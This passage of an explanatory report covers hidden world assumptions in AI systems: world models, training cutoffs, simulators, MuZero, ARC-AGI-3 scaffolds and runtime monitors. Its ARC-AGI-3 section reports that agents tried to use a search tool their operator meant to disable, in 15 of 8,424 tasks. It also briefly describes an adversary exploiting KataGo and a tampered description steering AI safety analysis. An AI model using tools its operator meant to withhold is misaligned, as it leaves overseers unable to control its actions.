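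That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only distance varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

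Their results for the board game Othello suggest a reason. Transformers trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But after fine-tuning on new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. The training objective required only legal moves, so training did little to make the models represent anything else about the board.

### Two objections to the orbit experiment

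*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to the model designers' choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins. At the start of training, bin 3,500 was no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on them.

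When Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep it stable, the result depended on how many past positions it could use. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that receives only the last two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one. A model that receives 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The researchers measured how well they could read each quantity from the model's internal activity:

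| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Liu's *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* argues that many models of the world can do equally well on a single task, and suggests training on more varied tasks. The two-position model found the force because its designers had hard-coded the assumption that only the recent past matters, which is correct for planets.

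The other objection, made by Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, is that fine-tuning a model to measure its knowledge can erase that knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment and also used a probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from a model's internal activity without changing the model. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and after training on that data, speed and distance became harder to recover from the network.

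Fine-tuning a model to test what it has learned can also overstate what it knew before the test. Internò and colleagues tested models that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A probe recovered the explosion's internal energy poorly (a correlation of about 0.2), but a fully fine-tuned model reached 0.71, apparently because it learned the task during the test.

Probes can also mislead, because they can recover a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six untrained networks passed a threshold its researchers had previously used. Internò and colleagues did include a control, in which a probe applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the trained network had made the force much easier to read. The original model probably contained approximate information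 about force. But that information did not lead to Newton's law when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on small datasets, which is a common way for developers to adapt models.

### A world frozen at training time

A language model's training data ends on a certain date, and the model has no clock to show how long ago that was. It may answer as if the date were even earlier, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data covers the most recent events thinly. Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that Llama 2, whose training data ran into 2022, mostly answered questions as if it were 2019. Further training to answer as of 2022 improved its performance on that year's answers by up to 62%. The model had therefore absorbed much of the newer information but did not use it by default.

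In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a more stubborn version of this mistake in a newer model, Gemini 3, which he had tested before its release. The model refused to believe that it was 2025 and dismissed the evidence he offered as fake. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and the model accepted the date once it could search. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that pasting in recent news may not be enough if the model treats the news as a trick. Even with search, a model has little reason to look up something it believes it already knows. A scaffold can easily supply today's date at the start of every session, but the date alone does not show what has changed since the model was trained.

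Software libraries cause similar trouble because their developers rename and remove functions. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025) tested seven models on code that used eight popular Python libraries. All seven suggested deprecated functions, which a library's developers advise against using and may later remove. They did so much more often when the surrounding code was old. Old code is a reasonable clue to what a project uses, but it also leads the model to repeat whatever is out of date.

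*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) gave models 328 Python problems, each for a particular version of a library, and checked the answers by running tests. Leading commercial models solved about half of them unaided. Retrieved documentation helped, but many problems remained unsolved. The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so the models had probably seen most of them in training. Their difficulty was therefore less a lack of information than that they had learned code from several years and could not reliably tell which version applied. Newer models may do better on these problems, but libraries can still change after a model's training data ends.

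### A simulated robot that slides along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues (2020) measured how well a popular robot simulator, Habitat, predicted performance in a real building. They scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then ran the same navigation models in both. The correlation between the models' virtual and real success rates was only 0.18, so the simulator was a poor guide to which models would succeed most often in the real laboratory.

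Much of the gap came from one assumption in the simulator about collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas a real robot tends to stop. Training rewarded the models for reaching the target, and sliding was often the quickest way there, so they learned to take shortcuts through spaces that a real robot could not cross.

The researchers turned off sliding and tuned the simulated noise in the robot's movements, and the correlation rose to 0.844. Other developers try to close such gaps by varying a simulator's friction or lighting at random during training. Random variation would not have closed this gap if every version of the simulator still let the robot slide.

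## Learning in place of built-in assumptions

Turning off Habitat's sliding rule worked because somebody had noticed it. A more general approach is to build in fewer assumptions and have the system learn how its surroundings behave. The clearest record of this approach comes from board games, where one laboratory removed assumptions in stages and measured the results.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

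AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its designers first trained a network to predict experts' moves, using about 30 million positions from human games. They described each position with hand-made features, such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones. The program then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it also ran a tree search, using the rules of Go to try out possible sequences of moves.

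Later versions needed less:

| Program | What its designers removed | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made features | Rules; the fact that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetry, which chess and shogi lack | Rules |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules for looking ahead | Legal moves in the current position; the result or score |

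AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. MuZero learns three functions to use instead:

s₀ = h(observations)

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)

(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

In MuZero, the function h turns what the program has observed into an internal state s₀. For each action a_k it considers, g predicts the immediate reward r_k and the next internal state s_k. From s_k, f predicts which actions are promising (p_k) and how much reward will follow (v_k). Training adjusts all three functions until their predictions match what happens in play and the search results. The internal state does not have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a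 record across 57 Atari video games, all without using a simulator in its search.

MuZero's designers still specified the reward, the possible actions and the episode, which is a self-contained game after which everything resets. MuZero also practised by playing the real game many times, under rules that never changed. A driverless car cannot learn about closed lanes by repeatedly driving into them.

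Self-play also adds an assumption that future opponents will resemble the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's approach. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although the adversary itself did not play Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. A strong human player could learn the trick and win without a computer's help.

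### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this history is typical. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use more of it, through search or learning, overtakes the hand-built system. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build systems that can discover things for themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

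The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. Computer vision owed much of its success to convolutional networks, whose designers had built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People also design the networks and collect and label the data, so in Brooks's view human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and objected to the energy that large models use.

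Later evidence partly supports Sutton on Brooks's example. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found in 2020 that a vision transformer, which has far fewer built-in assumptions about how images behave, did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images but better when trained on 300 million. People still had to choose the architecture and assemble the images, so Brooks's point about where human ingenuity goes still holds.

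Neither essay is mainly about premises that become false. For those, MuZero's results suggest a narrower lesson, that learning is most useful where a premise is unknown or likely to change, and that there is little drawback to keeping a correct rule that will stay correct. MuZero gained little at chess by learning what a move does, because the rules of chess never change and AlphaZero already had them right. It gained at Atari, where its designers had no rules to supply.

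### Why no learner starts without assumptions

David Wolpert showed in 1996 that learning without any assumption is impossible, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of three. The fourth label could be 0 or 1, and if both are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. With u unseen inputs, there are 2^u possible ways to label them. Every learning method averages 50% accuracy on the unseen inputs across all these labellings, so a method that beats 50% on some labellings must fall below it on others.

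The theorem treats all these worlds as equally likely, and in nearly all of them the labels are random noise. The real world is much more regular. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue that real datasets tend to have simple structure and that neural networks favour simple patterns, which would explain why one general method can work on many problems. So the theorem doesn't count against general methods, but it does mean their success depends on an assumption about the world. When the training data fit more than one rule, as with the motor whose heat and vibration always occurred together, an assumption of this kind determines which one the model learns.

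### Varying the simulator

Randomised simulation replaces one guess about the world with a range of guesses. Developers choose properties of the simulator, such as friction, lighting or an object's weight, and draw new values for each training run. The system learns the behaviour π that does best on average:

maximise E_{ξ∼p}[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of values, p is the distribution the developers draw it from, and J is the total reward. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

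In 2019, OpenAI used a version of the method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The software widened each range automatically as the simulated hand improved. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand and cube it was using. It often kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two fingers together, but it completed only about 20% of the hardest scrambles.

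The premise "friction is 0.5" becomes "friction varies between 0.3 and 0.9". The new premise is weaker and more likely to be true, but developers still choose which properties vary, and any they leave out stay fixed.

### Driving from camera to steering wheel

Uber's software passed a label from one stage to the next, and a wrong label led to a wrong prediction. End-to-end driving removes such hand-made interfaces. Developers train one network, or several together, to turn sensor data into a path or control commands.

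In an early example, Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia (2016) trained a network to steer from camera images, using about 72 hours of human driving. They did not program it to look for lane markings. They reported that the network steered the car on its own about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. Their formula counted each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving, so 98% means one intervention every five minutes.

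Later designs keep some intermediate outputs. Hu and colleagues presented UniAD in 2023. It still tracks objects and predicts their movements, but its stages exchange learned features, which can carry information that a class label would lose. This should help the system handle an object that fits no class, as long as the training data contains enough similar situations.

Training a system to copy a driver also relies on assumptions, including that the learner can see whatever made the driver act. *LEAD* (Nguyen et al., 2025) examined this assumption in the driving simulator CARLA. The driver in such research is usually a program with direct access to the simulator's state. It can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, which gives a network that learns from camera images an example of braking for no visible reason. *LEAD* restricted the information the driving program could use and gave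 the learner better information about its route. The resulting system scored 95 on the Bench2Drive test and more than doubled the previous best results on two others. The assumption had therefore been hurting performance considerably, although these results come from one simulator.

Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to an end-to-end design in 2024. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. The reports do not show how often this happens per mile, or whether hand-written driving code would have done better. But an end-to-end network has no separate rule about red lights for engineers to inspect, so to correct the behaviour, developers have to change the training or add a check outside the network.

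### Agents that learn the habits of one environment

Language-model agents can come to rely on the conveniences of their training environment in the same way. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning in five environments, including an online shop, a text-based household and a grid world called BabyAI. On average, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained 41 points in whichever environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the other four.

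Training in BabyAI lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the online shop from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, unlike the shop, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. That is plausible, but the same training raised the smaller model's shop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list cannot be the whole explanation. Retraining the model in BabyAI without the list would test their explanation directly.

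Training in all five environments gave good results in each, whether the researchers mixed the tasks or went through the environments in sequence. Such variety makes a model less likely to rely on one environment's quirks. But training won't correct an assumption that holds in all five, such as that the world changes only when the agent acts.

### DARPA's unannounced changes

Learning before deployment doesn't help an agent notice that something has changed since. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to study this problem. Its test domains included Monopoly, a crafting task in a version of Minecraft, a clone of Angry Birds and balancing a pole on a moving cart.

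Each trial was a series of games, the first of which followed the familiar rules. Then, at a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators changed something, such as an object, a physical property or a rule, and kept the change for the rest of the trial. The teams that designed the changes were separate from those that built the agents, so developers could not simply prepare an agent for the changes it would meet.

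The evaluators scored detection and recovery separately. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported a change after it happened and raised no false alarm before it. This standard is demanding because an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would spoil about 39% of its trials if 50 ordinary games came before the change (1 − 0.99^50). The evaluators also counted how many games passed before a correct report.

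The evaluators measured recovery by dividing the agent's performance after the change by a standard baseline agent's performance before it. If the baseline won 80% of games before the change and the new agent won 60% after it, the ratio was 0.75. In some trials the evaluators told the agent when the change occurred, which distinguished agents that failed to notice the change from those that noticed but could not adapt.

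HYDRA, an agent design by Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), plans with an explicit model of its domain and compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge too far, it searches for a small change to the model, such as a different value for gravity, that would make the predictions fit again. The team applied the design to pole balancing, the Angry Birds clone and the crafting task. It reported that agents could adapt very quickly to one class of changes in pole balancing, and people could read the repaired model to see what change the agent had inferred.

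The search can change only what the designers listed as adjustable. If the model has no term for wind, the agent can imitate wind only by distorting another term, such as gravity. Teams worked in different domains with different scoring methods, so their results do not combine into one success rate for the programme.

### Games without instructions

A SAIL-ON agent starts with a good model of its domain and has to notice when the model fails, whereas an agent in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark starts with no model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn the agent receives one or more 64 × 64 grids of coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo, or click on a cell. It is told to win, but has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what the keys do and what counts as winning.

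The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each completed level it is roughly

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a good human attempt and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels carry more weight because they combine what the player has learned so far. Official runs stop at about five times the human number, so even a slow success earns about 4% of a level's marks.

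When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, completing very few levels. People could complete every game, though some individuals failed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Leading models can therefore now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game of this kind.

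The games still have built-in assumptions. Their designers relied only on what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, can collide and may pursue goals. The game world does not change while the agent thinks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the mechanics are deterministic and the goals closed-ended, and that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world. An agent can repeat an experiment and get the same result, which it could not rely on when merging into traffic.

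Unlike MuZero, an agent can also learn without changing its network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game with short runs of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which it rereads later. With an open-weight model, no internet access and no training on the test games, the system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

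### Thirty points from the scaffold

The two setups give GPT-6.2 Astra the same games and controls. They differ in what the model retains between moves. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize published detailed results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at several settings for how much it reasons:

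| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted scaffold contained no hints about the games, and its runs cost less. The difference comes from the assumption that the model's visible notes contain everything it will need later. Anthropic's context resets relied on a similar assumption.

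The scaffold ARC Prize used earlier in the year was more restrictive. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of the later model found a larger gap.

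The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC series, objects to scaffolds made for these games but accepts general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it compares all models through the same interface, and because it thinks a generally intelligent system should cope with that interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%, according to Faisal. The adapted score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unknown environment, since erasing a model's reasoning tests something else.

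Scaffolds that contain knowledge of some games can fail abruptly on others. Researchers built one while looking at three public games, and the foundation then tested it on other games. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it.

### Agents without environment-specific logic

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether one agent could manage without built-in knowledge of its environment. The tests, run in September and October, used ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, text-based mazes and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. The agent's code, prompts and tools stayed the same throughout, and each environment supplied its own description.

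Rodionov then replaced the instruction to keep working until finished with one to stop and report when unsure. A script then reminded the agent of its goal, suggested rereading the description if necessary, and told it to continue, but nobody answered the report. For comparison, Rodionov also ran two agents with logic written for ARC-AGI-3. One had an added script that restarted a lost game. The other was a specialised agent that organised its records by level and had to keep a written model of the game.

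| Model and effort | General agent | With stop-and-report | With scripted restarts too | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The new instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, which Rodionov had not used when choosing the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, it made some results slightly better and others slightly worse.

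Sutton's argument fits part of this table. The general agent with the strongest model did far better than the specialised agent with GPT-5.5, so a better model helped more than a better scaffold. The specialised agent's lead over the general one also shrank from 25.6 points to 8.3, but scores near 100% limit how large that lead can be. The specialised scaffold gained 35% of the points the general agent missed with GPT-5.5 at high effort and 79% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum, so it was still valuable with the stronger model.

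None of the added logic gave the agent new information about the games. The description already explained when to restart, yet a script that reliably restarted at those times closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one. Having the right information was not enough for the agent to use it well. Extra computation may also explain some of the gain, because the better-scoring agents always used more. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent cost nearly seven times as much as the general one.

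More experience didn't always help. When agents solved seven practice mazes before the real one, GPT-5.5 did worse at both extra-high and maximum effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better at extra-high effort and had mixed results at maximum.

When setting up the study, Rodionov wrongly assumed that disabling web search in the agent's settings would prevent searches. A second search tool stayed available, and agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 tasks. Rodionov discarded the five groups of results that contained those attempts.

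If scaffolds remain useful, models might at least write their own. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes an experiment in which models built a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 and revised it twice after seeing results on five games. Across 27 attempts, the finished scaffolds ranged from useless to nearly perfect. The two revisions raised the average score on those five games by 8.4 points. The average gain on twenty other games was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have improved performance on those games.

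The models had written assumptions from five games into their code, much as human designers do. They also never kept an earlier version, even when the revised one was worse. Picking whichever version scored best on the five games would have raised the gain on the other twenty to 4.5 points, although Lehmann and Vahdati devised that rule after the experiment.

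## Finding, recording and monitoring assumptions

An AI system's design depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, however much the system learns. Developers often discover these assumptions when the system fails, but they can find many earlier by examining the design.

### Asking how each assumption could be false

The simplest method follows from Zave and Jackson's relation D, S ⊨ R. A developer writes down the requirement R and the specification S, works out what must be true of the world (D) for S to achieve R, and then asks how each of those assumptions could be false.

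Suppose a company wants an agent to tidy a folder that its staff share. The requirement is that the folder becomes less cluttered and everyone can still find the files they need. Under the specification, the agent moves any file that nobody has modified for 90 days to an archive, and deletes exact duplicates. This works only if nobody needs the archived files. To negate that assumption, the developer looks for a file that people need but never modify, such as a price list. The other rows of this table come from the same method:

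| Assumption | Possible violation | Consequence | Check or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs a file that has not changed for 90 days | Staff read a price list every day but never edit it | They can't find it | Check when someone last opened the file |
| No program relies on a file's location | A payroll script reads a tax table from the folder | The script fails | Leave a link in the old location |
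| Identical files are interchangeable | Only managers can open the folder that holds the other copy | Other staff lose access | Keep duplicates in a holding folder for 30 days |
| Nobody edits files while the agent works | Someone saves a change after the agent lists the files | The agent archives a document in use | Check the date again just before each move |
| The agent can see every file | The listing tool returns only the first 1,000 | The agent reports a half-tidied folder as finished | Compare the list with the folder's file count |

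Having to name an old file that somebody needs makes it harder to assume, without thinking, that nobody needs old files.

The safeguards also rest on assumptions. Some computers don't record when someone last opened a file, and backup software that reads every file can make them all look recently used. The developer can negate these assumptions too, but has to stop somewhere, because no list of conditions is complete. The developer can reasonably decide where to stop by considering the likely harm. A misplaced price list wastes a few minutes, but a deleted contract may be impossible to recover, so the developer should examine deletion most closely, or not let the agent delete anything.

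### Obstacle analysis

Van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier turned this kind of negation into a formal method, obstacle analysis, in 2000. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G

and O is consistent with Dom, the set of facts that the analyst accepts. In the shared folder, G could be "files that people use stay where they are", and Dom includes the agent's rule for archiving. "People use a file that nobody has modified for 90 days" is then an obstacle, because together with the rule it implies that G is false.

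The analyst starts from ¬G, looks for conditions that would cause it, and divides them into more specific ones until it is possible to judge how likely and how serious each one is. The designers can then prevent an obstacle, make it less likely, limit the harm, give the task to someone else or settle for a weaker goal. A list of obstacles is complete if ruling them all out guarantees the goal:

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

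The list is complete only relative to Dom. If the analyst wrongly accepts that no program reads files from the folder, the list can pass this test without including the payroll script.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis from MIT, is designed to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as intended. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe its four steps:

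1. List the losses that matter to the people affected, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.
3. Ask whether a hazard could arise if each control action were missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short.
4. Work out why each of these unsafe control actions might happen, and change the design if necessary.

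The Warsaw landing shows how step 4 can expose a world assumption. The unsafe control action was the failure to unlock the reversers once the aircraft had landed. An analyst asking how that could happen would examine the load on the shock absorbers, and then the ways an aircraft could be on the runway without loading both of them.

Hong and colleagues applied a modified version of STPA to an app in which a language model recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o to suggest most of the entries. It produced 1,159 hazards from 145 possible losses, which they merged into 50, and they designed controls for three. One control was a dashboard for monitoring the app's performance. In Step 3, they found that the dashboard would work only if an operator checked it regularly and did not start ignoring its alerts.

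The lists grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A language model can draft them cheaply (the 1,159 hazards cost less than $2), but people still have to judge which entries matter. Using a model can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and found hazards including a tampered system description that could steer the results.

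### Hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers have a separate standard for failures of this kind, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, whereas ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. Engineers following ISO 21448 look for weaknesses in the system's specification or performance, and for the "triggering conditions" that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

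In the Tempe crash, one weakness was that Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. An operator looking at a phone is foreseeable misuse.

Engineers also sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They can reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting how the car is used. To find the unknown ones, they need exploratory testing and reports from cars on the road, and they can never prove that none are left. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

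### How an assumption enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to write one for a learned component. One of its examples is a pedestrian detector whose developers assume the car will use it only in daylight.

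The developers first state this assumption as a minimum light level in the description of the operating environment. The main claim of the safety case is that the detector meets its safety requirements in that environment, so the evidence from training data and tests must cover that environment's light levels. Another claim is that the detector will keep meeting its requirements in operation. To support it, the developers must show that the car can detect when the light falls below the minimum and respond acceptably. In the AMLAS example, the car hands control back to a human driver.

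If the manufacturer later wants to allow night driving, its engineers can use the safety case to see which claims are no longer supported. Without that record, they might assume that a detector with good test results would work at any hour.

A more detailed record can include how common each condition is assumed to be. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) suggest a table listing, for example, 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with performance targets for each. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 5% otherwise. If 10% of its encounters with pedestrians are on rainy nights, it misses 7.5% overall, but if 30% are, it misses 12.5%.

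A finished safety case can help analysts find more assumptions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which analysts write down possible challenges to the case's claims. They then decide what evidence from operation would support each challenge, and how much of it should trigger a response.

### Inferring assumptions with EPIcuRus

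Software can find some assumptions automatically. EPIcuRus, a tool by Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, takes a component M and a requirement φ. It looks for a condition A on the component's inputs under which M always satisfies φ, written ⟨A⟩M⟨φ⟩. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model checker, which tries to prove a property for all possible inputs, checks whether the component always meets the requirement or never does. If it always does, no assumption is necessary, and if it never does, the component is faulty.
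2. Otherwise, EPIcuRus generates test inputs, simulates the component and labels each test as a pass or a failure.
3. It searches for a formula that separates the passes from the failures. The search uses genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful formulas.
4. The model checker tries to prove that the component meets the requirement whenever the formula is true. If the proof fails, EPIcuRus runs more tests and tries again until it runs out of time.

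The proof matters because a formula can be slightly wrong. For a controller that regulates two tanks, one run produced a formula requiring an input to be at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065. The requirement holds below 0.58 and from 2 upwards, but it can fail between 0.58 and 0.5855.

Gaaloul and colleagues started with 94 requirements for 12 components, 11 from Lockheed Martin and one from a satellite. The model checker could not handle 27 of the requirements, proved that 47 always held and refuted one. The researchers tested the remaining 19 with different shapes of input signal, which made 32 problems. EPIcuRus found a proven assumption for 31 of them in at least one of 100 runs. Only 47.9% of all runs with genetic programming succeeded, compared with 48.9% for random search, but genetic programming produced assumptions that ruled out fewer inputs. They allowed about 50% of a sample of inputs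 on average, compared with 42% for random search.

The unsolved problem came from the satellite's attitude controller, which keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction. With settings that favoured simpler formulas, EPIcuRus found an assumption that was proven sufficient in 16 of 100 runs, with about six hours of running time per success. A typical assumption required the satellite to be turning slowly about two of its axes. The engineers' own assumption had ten terms, and the model checker could neither prove nor refute that it was sufficient. Engineers at LuxSpace, the satellite's maker, considered the simpler assumptions useful, though one of the paper's authors works there.

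EPIcuRus works only on components that the model checker can process. The checker could not load the full satellite model, and the researchers had to replace 19 parts of the attitude controller by hand. EPIcuRus also searches only the inputs that the model includes. It can find a limit on how fast the satellite turns, but it cannot identify the assumption that a sensor must be mounted the right way round unless the model represents the sensor's position. Bennaceur and colleagues search more widely, through whole driving scenarios in a simulator.

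### What a runtime monitor can sense

Developers can keep checking an assumption after release with a runtime monitor, software that looks for signs that the assumption no longer holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each assumption, the signal to measure and how often, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for fixing the problem. The deadline matters because a warning is useless if it comes too late for the system to act safely.

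Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operational design domain monitor checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the stated limits.
- An out-of-distribution monitor rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation or level of detail would have been extreme in the training set.
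- An out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

The stated operating conditions also included clear daylight and good weather. The dataset recorded neither, so the operational design domain monitor could not check them. The researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to some images, but that monitor could not detect the changes because they did not affect the recorded position or angle.

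*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic limit. It studies an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position on a taxiway. The paper analyses the rest of the system as if the network could return any estimate, and calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. The most permissive monitor would compare each estimate with the aircraft's true position, but the aircraft needs the network because it may have no other way of knowing that position.

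A monitor that receives only the estimates has to reject every sequence that might be unsafe, including many that would have been harmless. The probability that it would stop the aircraft at some point approached 100% as the journey got longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network. The safety guarantee also depends on a simplified model of how the aircraft moves, which is another assumption.

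### False alarms and misses

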